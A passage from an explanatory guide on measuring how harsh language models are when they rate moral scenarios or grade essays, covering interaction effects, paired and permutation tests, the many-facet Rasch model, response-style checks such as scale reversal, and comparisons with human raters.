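Harshness accounts for less than a quarter of the variation, and the interaction for about a third. If each framework average has a standard error of 3 points, noise would contribute about 108 of the interaction's 1,500, so most of the interaction is real.

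A large interaction is a problem for any single harshness score, because the score then depends on which theories the researcher happened to include. For example, a team that used only deontology and care could get a different score for the same model than a team that used only the other three theories.

| Model | Average under deontology and care | Average under the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 68 |
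| B | 53 | 48 |
| C | 75 | 50 |
| D | 85 | 43.3 |

The first team would report that D was the harshest model, and the second that it was the most lenient. Both would be right about the theories they used. Without the interaction, every choice of theories would have put the models in the same order with the same gaps between them.

The percentages above describe only these twenty numbers. To estimate what would happen with other models and other theories, researchers calculate variance components instead. The reasoning is that a model's average over five theories contains a bit of interaction as well as harshness, so part of the 22.3 per cent does not belong to harshness. Each sum of squares is first divided by its degrees of freedom, which gives 1,000 / 3 = 333.3 for models, 1,980 / 4 = 495 for frameworks and 1,500 / 12 = 125 for the interaction. The components are then

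- models: (333.3 − 125) / 5 = 41.7, or 16 per cent
- frameworks: (495 − 125) / 4 = 92.5, or 36 per cent
- interaction and noise: 125, or 48 per cent

The two methods can give quite different percentages for the same data, so it is worth checking which one a study used before comparing its results with another's.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Any two models will differ a little on a small set of scenarios. Suppose the researcher now has ratings of six scenarios from models A and B, averaged over the five theories.

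| Scenario | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping a queue | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| Marta's lie | 55 | 38 | 17 |
| Shoplifting | 65 | 42 | 23 |
| Drink-driving | 75 | 58 | 17 |
| Blackmail | 85 | 62 | 23 |
| Armed robbery | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 20 |

Because both models rated the same acts, the researcher should compare them act by act. The six differences have a standard deviation of 4.1, so the standard error of their average is 4.1 / √6, or 1.7 points. The 20-point gap is nearly twelve times the standard error.

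Treating the two columns as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 11.5. The gap would then be only 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The ratings in each column vary widely because robbery is much worse than jumping a queue. The paired calculation removes this variation because it affects both models.

Resampling is another way to estimate the uncertainty, and it also works for statistics that have no simple formula. A computer draws six scenarios at random from the six, allowing repeats, and calculates the average difference. One draw might include Marta's lie twice, drink-driving once, blackmail once and the robbery twice, for an average of 17.3. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form an interval from about 17 to 23.

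With so few scenarios, this interval is too narrow. The standard formula for small samples gives 15.6 to 24.4. The two methods give increasingly similar results as the number of scenarios grows.

Each draw should take a scenario together with all its ratings, from every model, theory, wording and repeat. Drawing individual answers instead would count 60 answers about Marta's lie as 60 separate pieces of evidence about how A judges wrongdoing in general. Resampling only scenarios leaves out the effect of wording, so if the gap between two models changes from one wording to another, the computer should resample the wordings too.

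Comparing more models creates more chances for a false result. Four models form six pairs, and twelve form 66. If twelve models were equally harsh and the researcher tested every pair at the 5 per cent level, about three pairs would differ significantly by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent by the number of pairs, so each pair is tested at 0.83 per cent when there are six pairs and at 0.076 per cent when there are 66.

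A permutation test can be less strict than Bonferroni while still controlling false positives. If two models are equally harsh, each difference in the table could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore flips the signs at random, recalculates the average difference for every pair, and records only the largest. It repeats this thousands of times. An observed average difference counts as significant only if it exceeds nearly all of the recorded values, so comparing many pairs doesn't raise the overall chance of a false positive.

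A small set of scenarios limits what a study can show. Six differences have 64 possible combinations of signs, and only two of them, all positive and all negative, give a gap as large as the observed one. The p-value for A and B alone is therefore 2 / 64, or 3.1 per cent, however large the gap is. This is too high to pass the Bonferroni threshold for the six pairs among four models. Passing requires at least eight scenarios with four models and at least twelve with twelve models.

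A claim that a model is harsher in every framework needs no correction for the number of frameworks, because passing all five tests by luck is less likely than passing one. But requiring all five makes a real difference easier to miss, since noise in one framework can leave the whole claim unsupported.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The ceiling effect hides differences in harshness near the top of the scale. The many-facet Rasch model, developed for human raters, deals with this by estimating harshness on a scale with no upper limit. It also allows comparisons when some ratings are missing.

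Suppose the models rate acts from 0 to 4. The model looks at neighbouring ratings, such as 2 and 3, and asks how much more likely the higher one is. The ratio of the two probabilities is the odds of the higher rating. The logarithm of these odds is a sum:

log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = scenario + harshness + framework − threshold k

- The scenario term is how wrong the act is, so it is higher for robbery than for Marta's lie.
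- The harshness term belongs to the language model doing the rating, and applies to everything it rates.
- The framework term is higher for theories that raise everyone's ratings.
- The threshold is how hard it is to move from a rating of k − 1 to k. A scale from 0 to 4 has four thresholds.

A computer finds the values that make the actual ratings most probable. Only differences between the values matter, so the researcher has to choose a zero point, for example by setting the average harshness to 0.

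The formula gives the logarithm of the odds of the next higher rating, so adding one unit of harshness multiplies those odds by e, or about 2.7. For example, the thresholds could be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the scenario and framework terms for a fairly mild act could add up to 0.

| Rating | Probability at harshness 0 | Probability at harshness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 5.7% |
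| 2 | 40.3% | 25.7% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 42.4% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 25.7% |
| Average rating | 2.00 | 2.87 |

A rating of 3 is 0.61 times as likely as a 2 at harshness 0 and 1.65 times as likely at harshness 1, so raising harshness from 0 to 1 multiplies this ratio by about 2.7.

If the act is much worse, with a scenario term of 3, the average rating is 3.79 at harshness 0 and 3.92 at harshness 1. The same difference in harshness raises the average rating by 0.87 points for the mild act and 0.13 for the grave one. This narrowing follows from the Rasch model, so two models with nearly equal ratings for grave acts can still differ clearly in harshness.

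Published versions of the formula usually subtract the rater's term, because a severe essay marker gives lower scores. The sign is easy to misread. In the hate speech study described below, a rater with high "severity" is less likely to call a comment hateful, which is the opposite of harsh in the sense used here.

This model works poorly with a scale from 0 to 100 because the scale has 100 thresholds, and many ratings would appear too rarely to estimate them. Researchers can group the ratings into a few bands or collect them on a short scale.

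### What the Rasch model assumes, and how misfit shows

The formula has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a harsh model is harsher by the same number of units for every scenario and under every theory. It also assumes that all models share the same thresholds, and that ratings are independent of one another once the four terms are known.

The invented table breaks the assumption about interactions. The formula would give A a higher harshness value than C and so predict that A is harsher under deontology, but in the table C is harsher there by 16 points. It would also give C and D the same harshness value, because models with equal totals get equal estimates when every model rates every scenario under every theory. The computer will produce a harshness value for each model even when the assumption fails, so checks of fit are needed to tell whether the values mean anything.

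The basic check uses residuals, the differences between actual and predicted ratings. For the mild act above, the predicted rating at harshness 0 is 2.00, with a standard deviation of 0.96. An actual rating of 4 is 2.1 standard deviations too high, which squares to 4.3. The plain average of these squares, called outfit, should be close to 1 over many ratings. Infit is a weighted average that is less sensitive to a few surprising ratings. For either measure, a value well above 1 means the model's ratings are more erratic than the formula predicts, and a value well below 1 means they are too regular.

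Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5 to flag poorly fitting raters. They had 17 fairly small open-weight models grade 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and fitted separate Rasch models to these grades and to human ones. The two sets of estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37. The size of the residuals, which shows where graders remained unpredictable after allowing for harshness, correlated at only 0.15. The language models had more trouble than people with consistency, where 75 per cent of their cases counted as hard to judge, compared with 51 per cent for people. They had less trouble with coherence, where the figures were 35 per cent for the models and 57 per cent for people.

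Overall fit was acceptable in both groups, so fit can be acceptable on average even when one kind of case has large residuals. Researchers studying moral ratings should therefore also check residuals by framework. Cong and colleagues do not report how harsh each model was, and their software forced the thresholds into the right order, so they could not have detected problems with the scale itself.

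Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did test for such problems in *Rating the Raters*. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated how hateful social media comments were, a task closer to moral judgement than grading summaries is. Each model answered ten questions per comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. The thresholds for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were out of order, so a stronger answer did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment. The models still agreed well with one another about violence, so high agreement did not prove that the scale worked.

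To compare the models with people, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the terms for comments and questions at values estimated from human ratings. All nine models gave hateful ratings more readily than the median human rater. They then added an interaction between model and question, to show differences that a single harshness value per model would hide. Of the 90 interactions, 30 were statistically significant, when chance would produce nine at most. Every model applied the general label "hate speech" even more readily than its overall harshness predicted, but most were less ready than predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

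They also reversed the order of the ten questions. This made most models less likely to give hateful ratings, and the change was significant for four of them. The largest effect was in GPT-OSS 120B, whose odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.84, equivalent to a drop of 0.61 units of harshness. The four models were also the least capable of the nine on a general index, which fits the earlier evidence that irrelevant changes affect stronger models less. Each model rated each comment only once per condition, so the study cannot separate harshness from chance variation between repeats.

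In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less inclined to call comments hateful, with a correlation of 0.52. Models from the same company often differed a lot in harshness, so neither a model's capability nor its maker is a good substitute for measuring its harshness.

### Harshness in essay graders

Educational researchers have a practical reason to measure harshness, since a harsh marker can fail a student whom another would pass. In the single-author preprint *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026), Sunkavalli had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study tests whether models that agree about which essays are better can still differ greatly in harshness, so it is useful here even though essays are not moral scenarios and their graders have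 an official marking guide. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Average mark compared with human marks | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, and resampling the essays gave an interval of 212 to 226. All twelve correlations with human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a grader by correlation would have seen little difference between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although their scores for an average essay differed by about a fifth of the scale.

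The human marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers. This affects how far each model is from "the human standard", but not the gaps between models.

Sunkavalli also calculated variance components. Harshness accounted for 16.7 per cent of the variation in marks, and interactions between models and essays or essay topics for another 15.3 per cent. Repeats accounted for 7.8 per cent, and most of the rest came from real differences between essays. The harshness and interaction components were similar in size, whereas in the invented table the interaction component is three times as large as the harshness component. A single harshness value describes these graders reasonably well, as long as they are marking this exam.

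The harshness ranking from the Portuguese results does not carry over well to other exams. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays from four tasks. Every model was harsher than the trained human markers on every task, but the order changed. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were at opposite ends of the Portuguese results, were almost equally harsh in English, averaging 19.1 and 18.4 per cent of the scale below the human marks. The language, marking guide, scale and students all differed between the two sets, so it is hard to know what caused the change.

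The marking guide probably contributed. When the models gave the Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, their harshness shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. Rewording the guide also changed the order of the models, though less in Portuguese than in English. The rank correlation between the orders before and after rewording was 0.89 in Portuguese, where 3 of 55 pairs swapped places, and 0.56 in English, where 12 pairs did.

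Harshness also varied with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, the models gave the weakest fifth an average of 62 points more than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean. If a human mark is unusually low by chance, almost any second mark will be higher. The English essays had two human markers each, so Sunkavalli could sort them by one marker's scores and compare the models' scores with the other marker's, which removes this effect. The pattern remained in two of the four tasks, was absent in one and reversed in the other.

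For moral ratings, the equivalent would be a model that is harsh about minor wrongs and lenient about grave ones. Plotting the difference between two models' scores against the severity of the act would show this pattern. In the six scenarios above, A scores 25 points higher than B for jumping a queue and 15 points higher for armed robbery, but the scale's upper limit could account for some of this narrowing.

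The models disagreed more than people did about how strictly to mark. The two trained markers of each English task differed by 1 per cent of the scale or less, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15 to 33 per cent. The gap between the extremes of eleven graders tends to be larger than the gap between two. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, harshness still varied 8 to 15 times as much among models as among people, although two markers per task are very few for estimating human variation. The markers, unlike the models, had also been trained to apply the same standard.

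The Rasch model fitted these marks poorly. Infit was between 0.11 and 0.78, which means the marks were far too regular, because each language model gave all five Portuguese sub-marks in one reply and they tended to move together. Sunkavalli therefore relied on the ordinary averages and used the Rasch results as a description. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, as expected when every model has graded every essay. Averages are also enough to rank models in a study of moral ratings where every model rates every item. The Rasch model is more useful for handling missing ratings and ceiling effects, and for testing fit.

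### What happens when a provider updates a model

The same study compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. A positive number means the newer model gave higher marks, so it was more lenient.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
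| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were statistically significant in a permutation test corrected for multiple comparisons. Some new versions were harsher and others more lenient, even within the Sonnet family, so the previous change did not predict how harsh a new version would be. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 had far less effect, moving the average mark by at most 9 points in any of the eleven models tested.

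The correlation with human marks barely changed between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, rising from 0.51 to 0.53. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises marks for being far from the human ones, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. A change in harshness therefore affects some agreement statistics, but a fall in kappa does not show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient.

All the models ran on one cloud platform, so the changes could partly reflect how the platform ran them. Either way, a researcher who published the claim that "Claude Sonnet" marks about 56 points below people would have been right about version 4.5 but badly wrong about 4.6, which marked 189 points below.

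A small fixed set of items can detect such changes. Regrading 20 essays with both versions and comparing the paired marks would have caught each of the four larger changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Catching the 19-point change would have taken about 100 essays. Moral ratings may be more or less variable than essay marks, so a researcher should run a pilot before choosing how many scenarios to use. It also helps to rate the scenarios with the old version while it is still available. Midway through Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, so that model could not grade the English essays.

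### A checklist for "consistently harsh"

Before calling a model consistently harsh, a researcher should be able to answer yes to all of these questions.

1. Does the claim name the comparison group, and is the model itself left out of that group? A is harsher than B, but not consistently harsher than B, C and D together.
2. Did every model rate the same acts under the same conditions, with refusals reported?
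3. Is the model harsher in every framework? If the frameworks are ethical theories, is it also harsher when the prompt names no theory?
4. Is each of these differences larger than sampling error, using paired comparisons over scenarios and a correction for the number of model pairs?
5. Does the difference keep its sign under every reasonable wording, and on at least one other rating scale?
6. Does it hold for mild acts as well as grave ones, apart from any narrowing near the top of the scale?
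7. Does it remain after checking for response style, such as a habit of choosing high numbers whatever the question?
8. Does the claim give the exact model version and the date of the test?

A model that fails the third question, as A does when compared with C, may still be "harsher on average" if the average difference is larger than sampling error. The report should then list the frameworks in which the order reverses. If the differences are in the right direction but too small to pass the fourth question, as with B's leniency under utilitarianism, the study needs more scenarios to reach a conclusion.

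## Checking whether harshness is only a habit of using the scale

A model that tends to pick high numbers whatever the question will look harsh if 100 means "as wrong as an act can be" and lenient if 100 means "completely acceptable". This habit would produce both results even if the model had no moral view.

This is a problem for the comparison of models A and B. A's ratings are 20 points higher than B's under all five theories. Consistent harshness would produce this result, but so would a habit of adding 20 points to every answer. More scenarios, repeats or theories would not show which explanation is right, because the habit would affect them all.

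### Kinds of response style

Survey researchers call habits like this response styles. Three of them can distort moral ratings:

- Favouring agreement, or acquiescence, means agreeing with statements whatever they claim. A model with this habit looks harsh if the statement is "This act is wrong" and lenient if it is "This act is acceptable". A request for a number from 0 to 100 contains no statement to agree with, but favouring high numbers has the same effect.
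- Favouring the middle raises the ratings of mild acts and lowers those of grave ones. If the habit halves every rating's distance from 50, a 20 becomes a 35 and an 80 becomes a 65. The model then looks harsh about white lies and lenient about robbery, and its spread and framework range shrink.
- Favouring the ends does the opposite. It exaggerates the difference between mild and grave acts, and can turn a modest framework range into a wide one.

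### How much of a personality score is habit?

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) tested 56 models on questionnaires and tasks designed for people. Ten were proprietary, including three Claude and three GPT-5.4 models, and 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a 300-item personality questionnaire at temperature 0, with each item in a new conversation. The researchers compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

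The questionnaire measures five traits, and about half the items for each trait are reversed. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who favours agreement will agree with both. This makes it possible to separate the trait from the habit:

trait = midpoint + (average on ordinary items − average on reversed items) / 2

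bias = (average on ordinary items + average on reversed items) / 2 − midpoint

On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. A respondent who averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A respondent who averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

The correlation between respondents' averages on the ordinary items and on the reversed ones also shows whether they differ more in the trait or in bias. It will be negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with high averages on the ordinary items will have low averages on the reversed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Under the researchers' model, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + correlation) / 2.

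| | Correlation, across the five traits | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.82 to −0.69 | 9–16% |
| Models | 0.61 to 0.81 | 81–90% |

Five of the models gave the same number to every item. The correlations for the other 51 were still between 0.55 and 0.74, which puts the share due to bias at 78 to 87 per cent.

Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased, with a typical bias that matched the human median on two traits but was about twice as large on two others. Some models favoured high answers and others low ones, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias comes from a general tendency to agree with users, which would have pushed all the models the same way.

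They then added 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of them choices between lotteries, to see when a model's answers looked consistent. The fewer reversed items a measure had, the more closely its items correlated with each other. Across all 29 measures, the correlation for this relationship was −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people. The average correlation between items was 0.61 on measures with few or no reversed items and about zero on balanced measures, so the models had looked consistent mainly because the questions were all worded in the same direction.

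### Does this apply to moral ratings?

The percentages may not apply to moral judgements, because the study covered only personality and risk, and the researchers leave other subjects as an open question. Some personality items, such as "I like to go to parties", also make little sense for a language model, so its answers may depend more on the format than they would in a moral test, where the prompt contains the facts needed to judge somebody else's act.

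The percentages are also shares of the variation between models. The models' trait scores were all close to the midpoint, so even a moderate bias would account for most of that variation. If models really differ by 20 points in how wrong they consider a lie, the same bias would account for a smaller share.

But bias made the models look most consistent on questionnaires with no reversed items. Most tests of wrongness are similar, because a high number always means "worse", so A's steady 20-point lead over B could come from the same bias.

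To subtract a model's bias from its moral ratings, a researcher has to measure that bias with moral questions, on the scale that the study uses. A personality test cannot replace those questions, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable within one questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and tasks.

### Models avoid the ends of the scale

The formula above does not cover habits of favouring the middle or the ends of the scale. The best recent evidence on those habits comes from two audits of models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including age, education and job level, and asked them to answer 68 questions about work as those employees would. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) extended the comparison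 to 47 text-generating models. Both audits compared the models' answers with those of 263 people.

| | Answers at either end | Answers at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27% | 21% |
| Median of 47 models | 3% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | under 1% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 0% | about 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 12% | about 27% |

(The last two rows add the differences from people reported in the first audit to the human percentages.)

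The prompt in the first audit told the models to use the full range of the scale, but they still avoided the ends. A single simulated employee's answers had an average standard deviation of 0.79 scale points, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. Agreement was a much smaller problem, with an average shift of 0.24 human standard deviations. Newer models did not use more of the scale. If anything, the 11 added in the second audit used less of it, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

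Some of this caution may be reasonable. A statistical model using the same profiles predicted people's answers only 1 per cent better than using the answer frequencies of other respondents. A language model with so little useful information about an employee might well choose an answer near the middle. That reason does not apply to a rating of armed robbery, so the gap could be smaller for moral ratings. The differences between models are still a concern, because if one model avoids the ends of the scale as much as Claude Opus 4.8 did and another uses them as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, their spreads and framework ranges could differ for reasons unrelated to morality.

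A habit of choosing the middle can also affect scores that appear to measure values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models' answers to questions from the European Social Survey with those of about 50,000 people. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint and had the two highest scores for agreement with people, at 0.745 and 0.708. The score for each question is calculated by dividing the distance between the model's answer and the person's by the number of options, then subtracting the result from 1. With five options, a midpoint answer is never more than two steps from anyone's, so it scores at least 0.6, while an answer at one end can score as low as 0.2. Wightman and colleagues concluded that a tendency to give extreme or moderate answers did not explain their main findings about social groups, but that it could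 have contributed, especially for these two models.

### Check 1: reverse the scale

The first check is to ask about every scenario again with the scale reversed, so that 0 means "as wrong as an act can be" and 100 means "not wrong at all". Subtracting each answer from 100 converts it back to a wrongness rating.

On the original scale, A averages 70 over the six scenarios from queue-jumping to armed robbery, and B averages 50. Suppose B also averages 50 on the reversed scale. Here are three possible results for A:

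| A's average on the reversed scale | Converted to wrongness | Average of both versions | Estimated habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 44 | 56 | 63 | 7 |
| 70 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The estimated habit is half the difference between the original average and the converted one. In the first row, A is 20 points harsher than B on both scales, so a preference for high numbers cannot explain the gap. In the second row, 13 of the 20 points remain, and in the third none remain.

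Running the test only on the reversed scale would not be enough, because all the questions would still run in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues reversed the answer options throughout, and the relationship between reversed items and apparent consistency remained. They suggest reversing the scale for half the items, but have not tested this. Researchers can easily ask a language model every question both ways, since each version gets its own fresh conversation.

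The third row could also mean that A ignored the reversal and answered as if 100 still meant "very wrong". This would produce the same averages as a habit of adding points, but different scores for the individual acts. A originally gave queue-jumping 45 and armed robbery 95. If it adds 20 points to every answer, its ratings without the habit would be 25 and 75, so it should answer 95 and 45 on the reversed scale. If it ignores the reversal, it will answer 45 and 95 again.

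Microsoft-Decision-1 made this kind of mistake in the second audit. It was one of 14 models there that return a probability for each scale point instead of text, and it answered most negative statements as if they were positive. For example, it averaged 3.86 out of 5 for "I usually resist new ideas", while people averaged 1.86. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend including an item with a known answer to catch such errors. In a moral test, torture could serve as that item, since a model that gives it 100 on the reversed scale has almost certainly misread the question.

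Reversing the scale does not reveal a habit of favouring the middle. If the habit pulls a model's rating of 80 down to 65, it also pulls the equivalent rating of 20 on the reversed scale up to 35, which converts back to 65. The two versions agree, although both are wrong by 15 points.

### Check 2: ask how acceptable the act is

The second check changes the wording as well as the direction of the numbers. The researcher asks how acceptable each act is, from 0 for "completely unacceptable" to 100 for "completely acceptable". If model A is harsher than model B, it should give the same acts lower acceptability scores. If A gives higher numbers than B on both questions, it probably tends to give high numbers regardless of what the scale measures.

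The two ratings do not have to add up to 100. Someone could call Marta's lie to her brother's employer fairly wrong and still find it acceptable, because he is family and the stakes are low. Checking whether the two models keep their order is therefore safer than checking whether the gap is exactly 20 points.

If A passes the first check but fails this one, it may be using the word "acceptable" more generously than B does, rather than favouring certain numbers. The researcher could still report that A gives harsher ratings of wrongness, but should not call A harsher in general.

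### Check 3: include neutral and praiseworthy acts

A habit of giving high ratings should raise a model's wrongness scores for harmless and good acts too, whereas harshness should mainly raise its scores for wrong acts. A wrongness rating well above 0 for drinking orange juice is therefore a sign that the model may have this habit.

A rating of 0 for the juice is weaker evidence against a habit of choosing high numbers, because the label "not wrong at all" makes 0 an obvious choice even for a model that favours high numbers when the answer is less clear. A scale from −4 (very bad) to 4 (very good) is more informative because it puts neutral acts in the middle. On this scale, higher numbers mean better acts, so a model that favours low numbers will look harsh.

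| Act | B | A, if it is harsher | A, if it favours low numbers | A, if it favours the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's lie | −2 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Drinking orange juice | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Rescuing a stranger | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Marta's lie alone cannot show whether A is harsh or only prefers low numbers, because A gives it −3 in both cases. Scores for the juice and the rescue can distinguish these explanations, though the rescue is slightly less reliable because a strict model might also score good acts lower. The rescue is more useful than the juice for detecting a preference for the middle of the scale, which moves the scores of good and bad acts towards 0 but does not change the juice's score.

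### Check 4: use anchor scenarios

An anchor scenario is an act that the models should rate about equally if they use the scale in the same way. One example might be the theft of a stranger's bicycle. The researcher can choose anchors on which human raters agreed closely, and should choose them before seeing the models' ratings.

| | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle theft, if the models use the scale alike | 50 | 50 | 0 |
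| Bicycle theft, if A's numbers run higher | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Marta's lie | 55 | 38 | 17 |

If both models give the theft 50, A's higher rating of the lie probably reflects a difference in how the models judge lying rather than a general habit. If A gives the theft 70 and B gives it 50, a habit could explain the difference on both acts.

This check can't reliably separate a habit of using the scale from real harshness, because a model that takes a strict view of all wrongdoing will also rate bicycle theft higher. Human agreement about a case doesn't prove that two models should agree about it. Torture and orange juice are safer anchors, but their ratings are at the ends of the scale, where a general upward shift may not show. They are better for detecting a preference for the middle, as when a model gives torture 85.

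Anchors can therefore show that a difference is specific to certain acts, but if A rates everything higher, the researcher has to rely on the first two checks. The conclusion that A is harsher is reasonably secure if most of the gap remains after reversing the scale, A also rates the acts as less acceptable, and neutral acts get neutral ratings.

### What subtracting a model's average removes

Researchers sometimes try to remove response styles with arithmetic. Centring means subtracting a model's average score from each of its ratings. Standardising goes a step further and divides the result by the model's spread. Here is what each does to three models from the invented data set:

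| Theory | A, centred | B, centred | C, centred | A, standardised | C, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Deontological | 4 | 4 | 30 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Virtue | −4 | −4 | −15 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Care | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Contractualist | −2 | −2 | −5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

After centring, A's and B's ratings are identical. Centring has removed A's extra 20 points, whether they came from a habit of using the scale or from real harshness. Every model now averages 0, so the centred ratings cannot show which model is harsher.

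Standardising also removes differences in how widely the models' ratings vary. This helps if C's wide range comes from a habit of using the ends of the scale. But if C really responds more strongly than A to the choice of theory, standardising removes that difference too. A's rating under deontology is 4 points above its average and C's is 30 points above, yet the standardised values are 1.3 and 1.7. Standardising can also magnify noise. A's differences between theories may be only noise, but dividing them by A's small spread makes them look about as large as C's.

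Both methods are useful for studying patterns, such as whether two models give their highest ratings under the same theory. Centring is usually better if the size of the differences between theories matters. To compare harshness, researchers should instead average each model's ratings over the original and reversed scales. This cancels a preference for high or low numbers without forcing every model to the same average.

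## Comparing model ratings with human ratings

A model's ratings can be compared with people's if both rated the same scenarios on the same scale. The researcher subtracts the average human rating for each scenario from the model's rating, so a positive difference means the model is harsher. Averaging these differences within each moral foundation shows where the model is harsher or more lenient than people.

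As an example, the table uses the six acts matched for severity earlier. The human averages are real, but the model's ratings are invented. Both use a scale from 0 to 4.

| Foundation | Act | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |
| Fairness | Faking a serious foul | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| Liberty | Telling a girlfriend that she must convert | 2.5 | 2.9 | +0.4 |
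| Loyalty | A former US general refusing to buy American | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| Authority | Taking the car after curfew | 2.5 | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Sanctity | Offering sex in return for a drink | 2.6 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Average | | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |

The model is harsher than people about three of the acts and more lenient about the other three, and these differences cancel, so the overall difference is 0. Ignoring the signs, the average difference is 0.47. Reporting both averages shows that differences on individual acts have cancelled, although noise alone would also push the second figure above 0.

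The two scales also need to start at the same number. Some studies number the five labels from 0 to 4, while others, including *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, number them from 1 to 5. If the model ratings run from 0 to 4 and the human averages from 1 to 5, subtracting one from the other will make every model look one point more lenient than it is.

### Which people?

If American liberals rate the general's boycott at 2.0 and conservatives rate it at 3.0, a model that rates it at 2.4 is harsher than liberals and more lenient than conservatives. Earlier research that Kirgis cites suggests that such gaps are common, because liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weigh the five more evenly.

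The vignettes' creators recruited only people aged 18 to 40 to rate the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and aimed for equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, although Kirgis describes the raters as nationally representative of the United States. A model that is harsher than these raters may not be harsher than Americans in their sixties. The ratings also date from 2015 or earlier, so a gap between them and a recent model's ratings could partly reflect changes in public opinion.

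Some human samples are much narrower. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* collected new ratings of the vignettes from 39 people, mainly PhD students in computer science and psychology. This sample was adequate for its purpose of comparing the original vignettes with computer-generated ones, but it would be a poor basis for calling a model harsh.

Moral opinions do not always differ much between countries. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* reports one example, although its Iranian sample was 25 university-educated staff members of two Tehran hospitals.

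A model's estimate of what people in a country think is an unreliable substitute for asking them. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two models estimate the average answers to 36 questions about family and gender roles in 32 countries. GPT-4.1's mean squared error was between 0.25 and 0.31 for its five best countries, including the United States and Italy, and between 0.59 and 0.84 for its five worst, including France and Japan.

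### Twenty-one models and six moral foundations

Kirgis compared the ratings of 21 models with those of the original American panel. The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the newest included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model rated 116 vignettes from 0 to 4, using its provider's default settings. Some vignettes describe behaviour that breaks a social norm without being immoral, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one.

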